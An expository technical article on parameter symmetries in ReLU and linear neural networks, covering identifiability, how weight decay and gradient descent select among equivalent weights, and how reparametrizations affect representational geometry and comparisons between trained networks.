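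These percentages are only a proxy for the share of identifiable networks. A network with the maximum functional dimension has no continuous freedom beyond rescaling, but separate parameter settings may still compute the same function, such as one with some units turned around. Conversely, Grigsby and colleagues only conjecture that almost all settings without hidden symmetries reach the maximum. Sampling can also make the estimate too low, because it misses any crease that separates none of the sampled inputs, although varying the number of inputs didn't change their conclusions. All the networks were small and untrained, and Grigsby and colleagues left the effect of training on functional dimension to future work.

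## Which ReLU units can still be changed without changing the function?

Hidden symmetries arise when a unit never switches on, never switches off, or computes something that other units could compute instead. In a network with one hidden layer, this almost always requires an exact coincidence among the weights. In deeper layers, the right pattern of positive and negative weights is often enough to produce them.

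### Dead, duplicate and cancelling units

A dead unit outputs zero on every input. In the first hidden layer, a unit can be dead only if all its incoming weights are zero, because any other linear function is positive somewhere. A deeper unit receives only non-negative values, so negative incoming weights and a negative bias are enough to make it dead. For example, if $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of two ReLU units, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_1 - 2h_2 - 1)$ is always zero. Its incoming weights could be any other negative numbers, and its outgoing weights could be any numbers, without changing the network's function.

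Two units are duplicates if the incoming weights and bias of one are a positive multiple of the other's. Only their combined contribution matters, so one can share out their outgoing weights differently:

$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1) \;=\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1) \;=\; 7\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1).$$

Deleting the second unit would remove four-sevenths of the output in the first version and six-sevenths in the second. In the third, its outgoing weight is zero, so deleting it would not change the output.

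Units can also cancel without any of them being dead or duplicated. In 2020, Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu, in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks*, gave an example with six units:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2) = 0.$$

The three pairs compute $x_1$, $x_2$ and $-(x_1+x_2)$, which add up to zero. Multiplying all six outgoing weights by the same number therefore doesn't change the function.

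Grigsby and colleagues describe other mechanisms that need more than one hidden layer. If two connected units are never active together, the weight between them can vary. Take a second-layer unit that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-1) - w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)\big).$$

Whenever $x_1$ is positive, the first term inside is zero and the second-layer unit is off, so every positive $w$ gives the same function.

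A unit's incoming weights can also change without changing the function when the previous layer's values don't fill their space. With a single input $x$, let $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$. Whenever $h_1$ is active, $h_2 = h_1 + 1$. A second-layer unit could compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 3)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1 - 2)$ or $\mathrm{ReLU}(2h_2 - 4)$, and all three agree for every $x$. The function therefore doesn't determine whether this unit reads from $h_1$, $h_2$ or both.

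### Always-on units

A ReLU unit that never switches off acts like a unit with no activation function, and several such units together bring back the freedom of a linear layer. Suppose the running example's inputs lie between 0 and 1, and give each unit a bias of 1:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+1) = x_1 + x_2 + 2.$$

Mixing the units with $M = \begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}$ changes the values before ReLU to $2x_1 + x_2 + 3$ and $x_1 + x_2 + 2$. Both are positive on these inputs, so ReLU doesn't change them, and the outgoing weights $\begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix}M^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix}0&1\end{bmatrix}$ still give $x_1 + x_2 + 2$. The same $M$ changed the function when the inputs could have opposite signs.

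The mixed units must also stay on. The matrix $\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$ would make unit 1 compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which is off whenever $x_2 > x_1$. With the matching outgoing weights, $\begin{bmatrix}1&2\end{bmatrix}$, the output for the input $(0, 1)$ would be 4 instead of 3.

A larger bias solves this problem. If unit 1 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$ instead, it is on whenever both inputs are between 0 and 1, and subtracting 1 from the output bias restores the function. When the inputs are bounded, a large enough bias keeps any unit on, so every matrix in $GL(n)$ works. A set of $r$ always-on units then has $r^2$ dimensions of freedom, as in a linear layer, plus $r$ more for the biases.

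If the inputs can be any numbers, a first-layer unit with a nonzero incoming weight must switch off for some of them. Inputs to deeper layers are never negative, so a deeper unit with non-negative incoming weights and a non-negative bias is on for every network input. Petzka and colleagues point out that one can mix two units with only positive incoming weights using any invertible matrix of positive entries, since the mixed weights remain positive. This doesn't require exact weight values, because positive weights stay positive under small changes.

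These deeper inputs can be arbitrarily large, so no bias can keep a unit always on if it has a negative incoming weight. This limits how units can be mixed. If two units compute $h_1$ and $h_2$, then $M$ turns them into $2h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 + h_2$, which are still always on. But applying $M^{-1}$ to the original pair would give $h_1 - h_2$, which can be negative. The allowed changes therefore depend on the current weights, and the inverse of an allowed change is not always allowed from the same starting point.

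Always-on units aren't necessarily redundant, either. Petzka and colleagues show that two of them, with outgoing weights of 1 and −1, can compute $h_1 - h_2$, while one alone cannot. A single unit with non-negative incoming weights contributes only positive or only negative amounts, depending on the sign of its outgoing weight.

A unit's incoming weights are unlikely to all be positive by chance. If each weight and the bias were equally likely to be positive or negative, a unit with 10 incoming weights would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being always on for this reason, and for 100 incoming weights the chance would be negligible. Training could change this, but when Petzka and colleagues trained a simple network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they found that about half of each unit's incoming weights were negative. This is evidence against units with only positive weights,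 though it comes from one small network and doesn't measure how often each unit was active. A unit with some negative weights can still be always on if its bias is large or if the previous layer produces only a limited range of values.

### Turning a group of units around

The remaining symmetries come from the identity that made it possible to turn a single unit around:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z.$$

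If $z$ is positive, the left side is $z - 0$. If $z$ is negative, it is $0 - (-z)$, which is also $z$.

GELU and SiLU satisfy the same identity. If $\Phi(z)$ is the normal probability in the definition of GELU, then $\Phi(z) + \Phi(-z) = 1$, so

$$z\,\Phi(z) - (-z)\,\Phi(-z) = z\,\big(\Phi(z) + \Phi(-z)\big) = z.$$

The same proof works for SiLU, with the logistic sigmoid in place of $\Phi$. So a network that uses GELU or SiLU can have joint sign flips, even though the intertwiner groups of both functions contain only reorderings.

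As before, a group of units can flip together if the sum of $v_ia_i$, each unit's outgoing weight times its incoming weights, is zero.

Ramakrishnan gives an example with three units, in which

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2-1) - 6$$

equals

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2-x_1-x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+1) - 10.$$

By the identity, the three ReLU terms in the first expression minus those in the second come to

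$$(x_1+x_2-2) + (-x_1-1) + (-x_2-1) = -4,$$

and the change in the output bias from −6 to −10 makes up the difference.

The three creases form a triangle with corners at $(-1,-1)$, $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$. Inside it, all three units are off in the first network and on in the second, where their activations always add up to 4. The second unit is active when $x_1$ is below −1 in the first network and when $x_1$ is above −1 in the second. Collecting the inputs that activate this unit would therefore give opposite results in the two networks, even though they compute the same function.

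Ramakrishnan uses the example as a counterexample to a lemma by Grigsby and colleagues that a network has no hidden symmetries if its creases are visible and cross in the required way. For the output, the relevant crossings are between the first-layer creases and the curve where the output is zero. In the example, this curve crosses all three creases, so the lemma's conditions hold, yet the network has a hidden symmetry. A flip doesn't move any crease, so conditions about creases alone can't rule it out.

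This flip needs an output bias, which the networks that Grigsby and colleagues define don't have, so the example counts against the lemma only for networks that do have one. Ramakrishnan concludes that the conditions can guarantee at most that no nearby weights, apart from rescalings, give the same function, and leaves open whether they guarantee this.

### The complete list for one hidden layer

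For one hidden layer, the mechanisms above are the only ways to change the units without changing the function. To see why, suppose two networks compute the same function, neither has dead units, and no two units in the same network share a crease. The difference between the networks is then zero everywhere. Now choose a point that lies on the crease of exactly one unit of the first network.

1. The difference between the networks has no kink at this point, so some unit of the second network must cancel the first unit's kink.
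2. That unit must have the same crease and produce the same jump in slope. After rescaling, it is either identical to the first unit or its mirror image, with its incoming weights and bias negated.
3. Identical units cancel completely. Each mirror-image pair leaves a linear term $v_i(a_i \cdot x + b_i)$, and these terms must add up to a constant for the output biases to absorb.

The two networks therefore differ only by reordering, positive rescaling and joint flips. Petzka and colleagues prove this and also treat networks that contain pairs of units with opposite incoming weights. They combine the linear parts of all such pairs into one linear function, which a single pair of units can compute. Ramakrishnan proves a complete classification with a more algebraic argument and extends it to networks with several outputs, where the linear terms have to cancel in each output separately.

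Joint flips are rare in these networks because every entry of the sum of $v_ia_i$ must be zero, which gives one equation for each pair of input and output.

Flipping a group of units can also preserve the function approximately. If the group's sum is a small vector $s$ instead of zero, the flip changes the function by $s \cdot x$ after the output bias is adjusted. Twenty units have about a million possible groups, so with two inputs and one output, the smallest sum would probably be around a thousandth of the typical size. With hundreds of inputs, even the smallest sum would usually be large. Petzka and colleagues also warn that near-coincidences could have effects in practice.

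### Flips and hidden creases with two hidden layers

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, find all the symmetries of networks with two hidden layers and an output layer. They assume generic weights and a first hidden layer no wider than the input. The first layer's outputs can then take any non-negative values, so one can analyse the second layer on its own unless it hides a first-layer crease.

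In the second layer, an always-on unit can make up for a flip that would otherwise change the function. Suppose that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are first-layer outputs and the network computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + 2h_2).$$

The second term is always on. Flipping the first term leaves $h_1 - h_2$ to account for, and the always-on unit can absorb it:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1 + h_2).$$

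For $h = (3, 1)$, the first version gives $2 + 5$ and the second gives $0 + 7$. But the flip would have failed if the always-on unit had started as $h_1 + \tfrac12h_2$, because it would have had to become $2h_1 - \tfrac12h_2$, which isn't always on.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues determine when such flips are possible for a generic network with no spare units. Let $r$ be the number of always-on units in the second layer, $n$ the number of first-layer units and $m$ the number of outputs.

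- If $r$ is smaller than both $n$ and $m$, the other units can't flip.
- If $r = n$ and $n \le m$, any group of the other units can flip. Each always-on unit can simply copy one first-layer value, and the outgoing weights can then produce any linear function.
- If $r = m$ and $m < n$, some flips may work and others may not, as in the example above.
- If $r = m + 1$ and $m + 1 \le n$, any group can flip again. The outgoing weights of $m+1$ units can point in enough different directions to produce any linear function from non-negative incoming weights.

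A different kind of symmetry appears when the second layer hides a first-layer crease. Take the running example's first layer and let a single second-layer unit compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 1\big).$$

The first unit's crease is at $x_1 = 0$, but the second-layer unit is off everywhere along it and the output shows no trace of it. One can therefore move the crease by adding $t$ to the first unit's bias and subtracting $t$ from the second-layer unit's bias:

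$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 1 - t\big).$$

This gives the same function for every $t \ge -1$, so we can't tell from the function whether the first unit starts to respond at $x_1 = 1$, $x_1 = 0$ or $x_1 = -100$.

When the second layer has only one unit, the first layer has another form of freedom. The same function is also

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2) - 1\big).$$

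If $x_2$ is positive, the middle term is zero and both versions reduce to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1)$. If $x_2$ is negative, both reduce to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$. The first unit's input is $x_1$ in one network and $x_1 - x_2$ in the other, so the function doesn't determine even the direction of that unit's incoming weights. With two or more second-layer units, the hidden crease can still shift but can't rotate, because each second-layer unit has a piece of its own crease parallel to the hidden one, and these pieces determine the hidden crease's direction.

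For this class of networks, with at least two first-layer units, Gegenfurtner and colleagues reduce identifiability to a check of signs. A generic network has a hidden symmetry exactly when the second layer's incoming weights and biases contain at least one of these patterns:

- one unit's weights and bias are all negative, which makes it dead;
- one unit's weights and bias are all positive, which makes it always on;
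- every unit has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, and all other weights and biases are negative, which hides a crease.

If every weight and bias is equally likely to be positive or negative, counting these patterns shows that about 85% of networks are identifiable when both hidden layers have five units, and about 99% when both have ten. Grigsby and colleagues estimated that only 25% of networks with three hidden layers of five units reach the maximum functional dimension. Identifiability and maximum functional dimension are slightly different properties, but the gap suggests that a third hidden layer adds many symmetries.

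### Why checking pairs of layers is not enough

For polynomial activations, Usevich and colleagues could check identifiability separately for each pair of successive weight matrices. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that this does not work for ReLU. They show that any architecture with three hidden layers, where neither of the first two is wider than the layer before it, has some weights for which the first and second layers are identifiable together, and so are the second and third, but all three together are not.

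A small calculation shows how a symmetry can escape a check of this kind. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the first layer's outputs, and suppose the next two layers contain

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1 - h_2), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 - u_2 + 1).$$

In the full network, $h_1$ is never negative, so $u_1$ is never smaller than $u_2$ and the last unit is always on. One can therefore raise its bias and adjust the next layer's biases to compensate. Without the first layer, $h_1$ and $h_2$ could be any numbers, and the last unit could be off. At $(-2, -6)$, for example, $u_1 = 2$ and $u_2 = 4$, which turns it off. One cannot tell from the signs of the unit's weights that it is always on in the full network, since one weight is positive and the other negative.

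### Symmetries that hold only on the data

Some of these changes preserve the function on every input, and others only on a restricted set. A deeper unit with positive weights and a positive bias is on for all inputs. The units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+1)$ are always on only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay above −1, which holds for pixel values between 0 and 1 but not for arbitrary numbers. A unit that is on for every training image may switch off on a new one, where mixing it with other units could change the network's output.

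Preserving the output on a finite list of inputs leaves far more freedom to change the units than preserving it on a whole region. Suppose the only data point for the running example is $(3, 2)$, where the output is 5. Changing unit 2 from $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ to $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2)$ raises its value from 2 to 4. If unit 1's outgoing weight is also reduced to $\tfrac13$, the output is still $\tfrac13 \cdot 3 + 4 = 5$, but at $(1, 1)$ it rises from 2 to about 2.33.

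Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. If a hidden layer has more than $k$ units, and the values of some $k$ of them on $k$ data points form an invertible matrix, one can change the incoming and outgoing weights of all the other units freely. One then solves for outgoing weights of those $k$ units that restore the output on every data point. This requires no special structure in the rest of the layer or in its activation function.

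They also trained models to find such changes. In a small sigmoid network with a single data point, the learned change moved the selected weights by a median of 12% and almost preserved the output. The changed weights produced much larger errors on new inputs.

Using one 16-token passage, Zhao and colleagues changed one unit in the third layer of Pythia-1B, an open language model, and adjusted other units to compensate. The model's scores for the next token changed about 129 times less than under a random change of similar size. Removing the compensation made the error 49 times larger. The selected weights moved by only about 0.07%, so the experiment gives no evidence that a trained unit can become a very different one. It shows that a network can have directions of near-symmetry on particular text, but testing only that text wouldn't establish whether they extend to other text.

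## What do weight decay and gradient descent settle that the function leaves open?

A fibre can contain infinitely many weight settings, but training ends at one of them, so it may determine properties of the weights that the function doesn't. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, fixes the scale of each ReLU unit. In a linear layer, it fixes lengths and angles in activation space but doesn't single out any axes. Gradient descent without the penalty largely preserves any initial imbalance in the weights.

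### How weight decay fixes the scale of a ReLU unit

In plain gradient descent, weight decay amounts to adding the squared weights to the training loss $L$ and minimising

$$L + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big(\lVert W_1\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2\big),$$

where $\lVert W\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Every weight setting in a fibre has the same $L$, so the penalty alone decides between them.

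Take a ReLU unit with incoming weights $a$ (including its bias, if the penalty covers biases) and outgoing weights $v$. Rescaling it by $c$ changes its share of the squared weights to

$$c^2\lVert a\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{c^2}.$$

This sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, which happens at exactly one positive value of $c$. The incoming and outgoing weights then have the same norm (the square root of their sum of squares). In the running example, unit 1 has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, which add 2 to the sum. The version with weights 5 and $\tfrac15$ computes the same function but adds 25.04. Reordering the units doesn't change the sum, so the sum doesn't determine their order.

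In a deeper network, one unit's outgoing weights are other units' incoming weights, so the scale that minimizes the weight decay penalty for one unit depends on the scales of the units it connects to. The penalty is a convex function of the logarithms of the scale factors, so only one set of scales minimizes it, as long as every unit lies on a path of nonzero weights from input to output. At that minimum, each unit's incoming weights have the same norm as its outgoing weights.

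Each unit is balanced wherever penalised gradient descent converges, even if the loss there isn't the lowest possible. At such a point, no small change to the weights affects the penalised loss to first order. Rescaling a unit never affects $L$, so it can't affect the penalty to first order either, which means the unit must be balanced.

### Why the same penalty leaves a linear layer free to rotate

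In a linear layer, one can apply any small change of basis $M = I + \varepsilon K$. To first order, this changes the sum of squares by

$$2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{tr}\big(K(W_1W_1^\top - W_2^\top W_2)\big),$$

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. At a resting point this must be zero for every $K$, so

$$W_1W_1^\top = W_2^\top W_2.$$

The diagonal entries of this equation give the same balance of norms as for ReLU. The off-diagonal entries also require the dot product of any two units' incoming weights to equal the dot product of their outgoing weights.

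Suppose the weights satisfy the equation and both sides equal an invertible matrix $G$. If a change of basis $M$ gives new weights that also satisfy it, then $PGP = G$, where $P = M^\top M$. Multiplying by $G^{1/2}$ on both sides gives

$$\big(G^{1/2}PG^{1/2}\big)^2 = G^2.$$

A positive definite matrix has only one positive definite square root, so $G^{1/2}PG^{1/2} = G$ and $P = I$, and therefore $M$ is in $O(n)$. Conversely, every matrix in $O(n)$ leaves the sum of squares unchanged. For 1,000 units, the penalty reduces the freedom in choosing $M$ from 1,000,000 dimensions to 499,500, but the penalty is still the same for every set of perpendicular axes.

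The pairs of weight matrices that Furman and colleagues build from the singular value decomposition have the smallest possible sum of squares, and Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* that no other pairs do. If the decomposition of the product is $USV^\top$, these pairs are

$$W_1 = R\sqrt{S}\,V^\top, \qquad W_2 = U\sqrt{S}\,R^\top,$$

where the columns of $R$ are the freely chosen perpendicular directions in activation space.

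In the linear running example, the squared weights now sum to about 2.83 for every choice of $R$, compared with 4 for the original weights, and the hidden layer contains only $x_1 + x_2$. The function alone does not determine whether a linear layer with spare units keeps information that the output never uses, but the penalty removes that information. With ReLU, the original weights already have the smallest possible sum of squares, so the two units still carry $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately.

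### What gradient descent conserves

Without a penalty, gradient descent minimises a loss that does not favour balanced weights. Its behaviour is easier to study in gradient flow, an idealised version with infinitely small steps, in which each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight.

Let $g_a$ and $g_v$ be the derivatives of $L$ with respect to a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Since rescaling the unit doesn't change $L$, differentiating $L(ca, v/c)$ at $c = 1$ gives

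$$a \cdot g_a - v \cdot g_v = 0.$$

Under gradient flow, $a$ changes at rate $-g_a$ and $v$ at rate $-g_v$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2\big) = -2\,(a \cdot g_a - v \cdot g_v) = 0.$$

The difference between the squared norms therefore never changes. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) prove this in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* for every hidden unit of a deep network with ReLU, leaky ReLU or no activation function. In convolutional networks, where many connections share one weight, they prove it for the total squared norms of neighbouring layers.

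A linear layer allows every change of basis, so the same argument works for every matrix $K$ and gives a stronger result: the whole matrix

$$W_1W_1^\top - W_2^\top W_2$$

stays constant. Du and colleagues show that only the two weight matrices on either side of the layer need to have no activation function between them. The rest of the network can be nonlinear.

If all the weights start small, the difference between the squared norms of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights starts small and stays small. Du and colleagues suggest this is why trained networks tend to have layers of similar magnitude. But if a unit starts with incoming weight 5 and outgoing weight $\tfrac15$, its difference stays at 24.96 without weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the difference in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$, though this can be slow. With $\lambda = 0.0001$ and a step size of 0.1, the difference takes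 about 35,000 steps to halve.

The initial imbalance can also affect which function the network learns. Suppose a network has one output, and a unit starts with outgoing weight $v = 2$ and an incoming weight vector $a$ of norm 1. Since $\lVert a\rVert^2 - v^2$ stays at $-3$, $v^2$ is always at least 3, so $v$ can't pass through zero and stays positive. Nurisso and colleagues show that units like this can make the best solution unreachable under gradient flow.

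Some reparametrizations that exist only for particular weights also give conserved quantities. Gegenfurtner and colleagues find that the freedom to mix always-on units gives such quantities, but symmetries that come from combining layers, such as shifting a crease that the next layer hides, do not.

### What finite steps change

Real gradient descent takes steps of some size $\eta$, which replace $a$ with $a - \eta g_a$ and $v$ with $v - \eta g_v$. The terms proportional to $\eta$ still cancel, but the terms in $\eta^2$ remain, so each step changes the difference of squared norms by

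$$\eta^2\big(\lVert g_a\rVert^2 - \lVert g_v\rVert^2\big).$$

Suppose we train the running example on the input $(1, 0)$ with a target of 2 and a loss of half the squared error. When unit 1's weights are 5 and $\tfrac15$, the loss has derivatives $-0.2$ and $-5$ with respect to them. One step of size 0.01 moves the weights to 5.002 and 0.25, which lowers the difference between their squares from 24.96 to about 24.9575 and raises the output from 1 to about 1.25. Starting from weights of 1 and 1, the same step would raise the output only to about 1.02, so two networks that compute the same function can learn at very different speeds.

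In this example the outgoing weight has the larger derivative, which is typical when a unit's incoming weights are large and its outgoing weights are small. Finite steps then reduce the imbalance between the weights. But the imbalance stops changing when the two derivatives have equal norms, and the weights may still have unequal norms at that point.

Du and colleagues prove that, when factorizing a low-rank matrix into two, the imbalance stays small if the step size shrinks fast enough during training. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives equations for how such combinations of weights change under weight decay, momentum, random batches and finite steps. In one image classifier, the equations cover 12,751 combinations.

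Taking finite gradient steps doesn't give a linear layer preferred axes. If we change the initial weights from $W_1$ and $W_2$ to $RW_1$ and $W_2R^\top$ for some rotation $R$, their gradients rotate in the same way, so the weights after every step are rotated copies of those from the original run. Weights drawn independently from the same normal distribution are equally likely to start at the original or the rotated values. Momentum and weight decay preserve this symmetry, but optimizers that scale each weight's step separately, such as Adam, do not.

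### Which rules determine the geometry of a linear layer

A rotation changes every unit but preserves the lengths of hidden vectors and the angles between them. A similarity matrix records both. Its entry for two inputs is the dot product of their hidden vectors. If the columns of $X$ are the inputs and the columns of $H = W_1X$ are the hidden vectors, the similarity matrix is $H^\top H$.

Braun and colleagues ask which rules for choosing among the weights of a linear network with one hidden layer determine this matrix. They consider all weights that minimise the mean squared error on the training data and compare four rules:

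| Rule | Is the similarity matrix unique? |
|---|---|
| Any weights that minimise the error | No |
| Smallest $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ | No |
| Smallest $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Yes |
| Smallest $\lVert W_1\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Yes |

Choosing the smallest product of the weight matrices determines the function but not the hidden vectors, because every change of basis in the hidden layer leaves the product unchanged. In a task where the network learned the positions of items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task perfectly.

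The last two rules restrict the layer's own values or weights and leave only a rotation free. They give different similarity matrices unless the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In the hierarchy task, the values of individual units still looked arbitrary under both rules, but the similarity matrix reflected the hierarchy. Someone studying that layer one unit at a time would therefore miss structure that is clear from the angles between hidden vectors.

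Performance on new data and robustness to input noise depend only on the product $W_2W_1$, so neither can favour one geometry over another. Robustness to noise in the weights depends on the individual matrices, because errors in $W_2$ multiply the hidden values and errors in $W_1$ pass through $W_2$. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss therefore grows with $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$, and the most robust networks are exactly those that the third rule selects.

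This affects methods that compare networks by their hidden layers. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden values from another's, the accuracy depended mainly on which rule had selected the weights, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

They also tested ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST. Starting from a trained network, they adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images together looked like a picture of two elephants. The predicted label of every training image stayed the same, but the exact outputs did not. Using only exact reparametrizations, which leave the outputs unchanged, they could also produce a similarity matrix that no longer reflected the task. Rescaling units, duplicating them or adding units with no effect on the output made the networks more sensitive to weight noise,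 as the linear theory would suggest. Duplication did less harm than the other changes because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

The theory doesn't show that any particular training method reaches the minimum-norm weights. Braun and colleagues set that question aside and describe a preference for such weights as an inductive bias that needs its own justification. They also note that their ReLU reparametrizations may not include every possible one.

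### How ReLU networks with one function can differ in geometry

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues take up the same question for networks with one hidden layer and an activation function. They show that every reparametrization in their catalogue affects the hidden values through just three operations and their inverses:

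- **Addition** brings in a new unit whose effect on the output is zero or cancels with that of other units.
- **Duplication** copies a unit and divides its outgoing weights among the copies.
- **Scaling** multiplies a unit's values by a nonzero number.

Turning a group of ReLU units around, for instance, amounts to adding the reversed units and removing the originals.

These operations can greatly change the angles between hidden vectors. In the ReLU running example, the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have perpendicular hidden vectors. Adding a third unit that computes $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and has an outgoing weight of zero changes the hidden vectors to $(1, 0, 10)$ and $(0, 1, 10)$, which are only about 8 degrees apart, without changing the function.

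The similarity matrix is a sum of one term per unit. For ReLU, Theiss and colleagues divide these terms into essential ones, from units whose creases appear in the function, and auxiliary ones, from all other units. Every network that computes the function needs at least one unit for each of these creases. Scaling can give the essential terms any positive weights, and spare units can add auxiliary terms.

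Researchers often judge how alike two systems are, such as a network and recordings from a brain, by the correlation between their similarity matrices. Theiss and colleagues fix a ReLU network's function and a reference matrix, and ask what range of correlations is possible. The range grows with every unit added until it reaches a maximum that doesn't depend on the function.

If the test inputs are affinely independent, meaning that none is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), the correlation with any reference can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. With $P$ test inputs, this takes at most $\tfrac12P(P-1) - 1$ units beyond the minimum the function needs, so 44 extra units are enough for 10 inputs. Generic inputs with $d$ coordinates are affinely independent if there are at most $d + 1$ of them, so the result is relevant to tests that use a modest number of images.

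Other sets of inputs do limit the geometry. For the single-number inputs −1, 0 and 1, no ReLU network can correlate positively with a reference in which the two outer inputs are similar and the middle one differs from both. Any unit that is active at −1 and 1 must also be active at 0, which makes the middle input resemble the outer ones.

### When the minimum norm gives a unique geometry

Choosing the smallest sum of squared weights removes most of this freedom. For each crease in a ReLU network's function, let $w_j$ be the incoming weights and bias of a unit with that crease and $v_j$ its outgoing weights. The total $\beta = \sum_j \lVert w_j\rVert v_j$ is the same for every network with this function, because it determines the size of the kink. The squared weights of these units satisfy

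$$\sum_j\big(\lVert w_j\rVert^2 + \lVert v_j\rVert^2\big) \;\ge\; 2\sum_j \lVert w_j\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert \;\ge\; 2\lVert\beta\rVert.$$

The weights reach the lower bound only if every unit is balanced and all the outgoing weights for any one crease point in the same direction. Units that don't contribute to a visible crease must have zero weights. The auxiliary terms then vanish, and each crease contributes to the similarity matrix in proportion to $\lVert\beta\rVert$.

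Theiss and colleagues prove that the resulting geometry is unique, and stays the same as the network gets wider, under two conditions. The first is that some network reaches the bound. This fails for $f(x) = x$, which has no creases and therefore a bound of zero, because a ReLU network without a separate linear term can't compute it with all weights at zero. The second condition is that the matrices $\beta u^\top$, one for each crease, are linearly independent, where $u$ is $w_j$ scaled to length 1. Linear independence leaves only one way to choose the active sides of the creases.

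The running example meets both conditions, so at minimum norm the hidden vectors for $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular however many spare units the network has. Six two-unit networks that Theiss and colleagues found by gradient descent also meet both conditions. These networks solve XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on.

A tent-shaped function fails the second condition. It is zero up to $x = -1$, rises to 1 at $x = 0$ and falls back to zero at $x = 1$. It equals both

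$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

and the mirror image of this expression, with $-x$ in place of $x$. After balancing, both versions have the same minimum norm. But at $x = 2$ all three units are active in the first version and none are in the second. Three to five units allow just these two geometries, and six or more allow a continuous range between them.

The units may not be unique even when the geometry is. Unit 1 of the running example has incoming and outgoing weights of 1. Replacing it with two copies whose weights are all $\sqrt{1/2}$ preserves the function, the sum of squares and every angle between hidden vectors. So does an uneven split, with weights of $\sqrt{0.9}$ for one copy and $\sqrt{0.1}$ for the other. Weight decay therefore removes the freedom to rescale a single unit, but it doesn't determine how a unit's contribution is divided among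 its duplicates.

Theiss and colleagues limit their results to the reparametrizations in their catalogue, which they don't claim is complete. The catalogue does cover every mechanism in the complete list for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. With more layers, the next layer can also hide or merge what an earlier one computes, which their results don't cover.

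## Do separately trained networks match once units are reordered and rescaled?

Separately trained networks match only partly after their units are reordered and rescaled. In small image classifiers, these changes account for a good part of the difference between two training runs, but a general linear map accounts for more. In transformers, one part of the network lines up well only after a rotation.

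The symmetry theorems can't answer this question because they apply only to networks that compute exactly the same function. Two training runs that start from different random weights usually produce different functions. For instance, both networks may classify 91% of test images correctly but get different images wrong. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) that even similar functions don't guarantee similar hidden layers.

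### How to match units

One way to compare units is to run both networks on the same inputs and correlate the units' activations. Multiplying a unit's activations by a positive number doesn't change their correlations, so rescaling doesn't affect the comparison. Another way is to scale each unit's incoming weights to length 1, adjust its outgoing weights to compensate, and compare the weights directly. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, normalises the weights this way but compares the sets of inputs on which two ReLU units are active.

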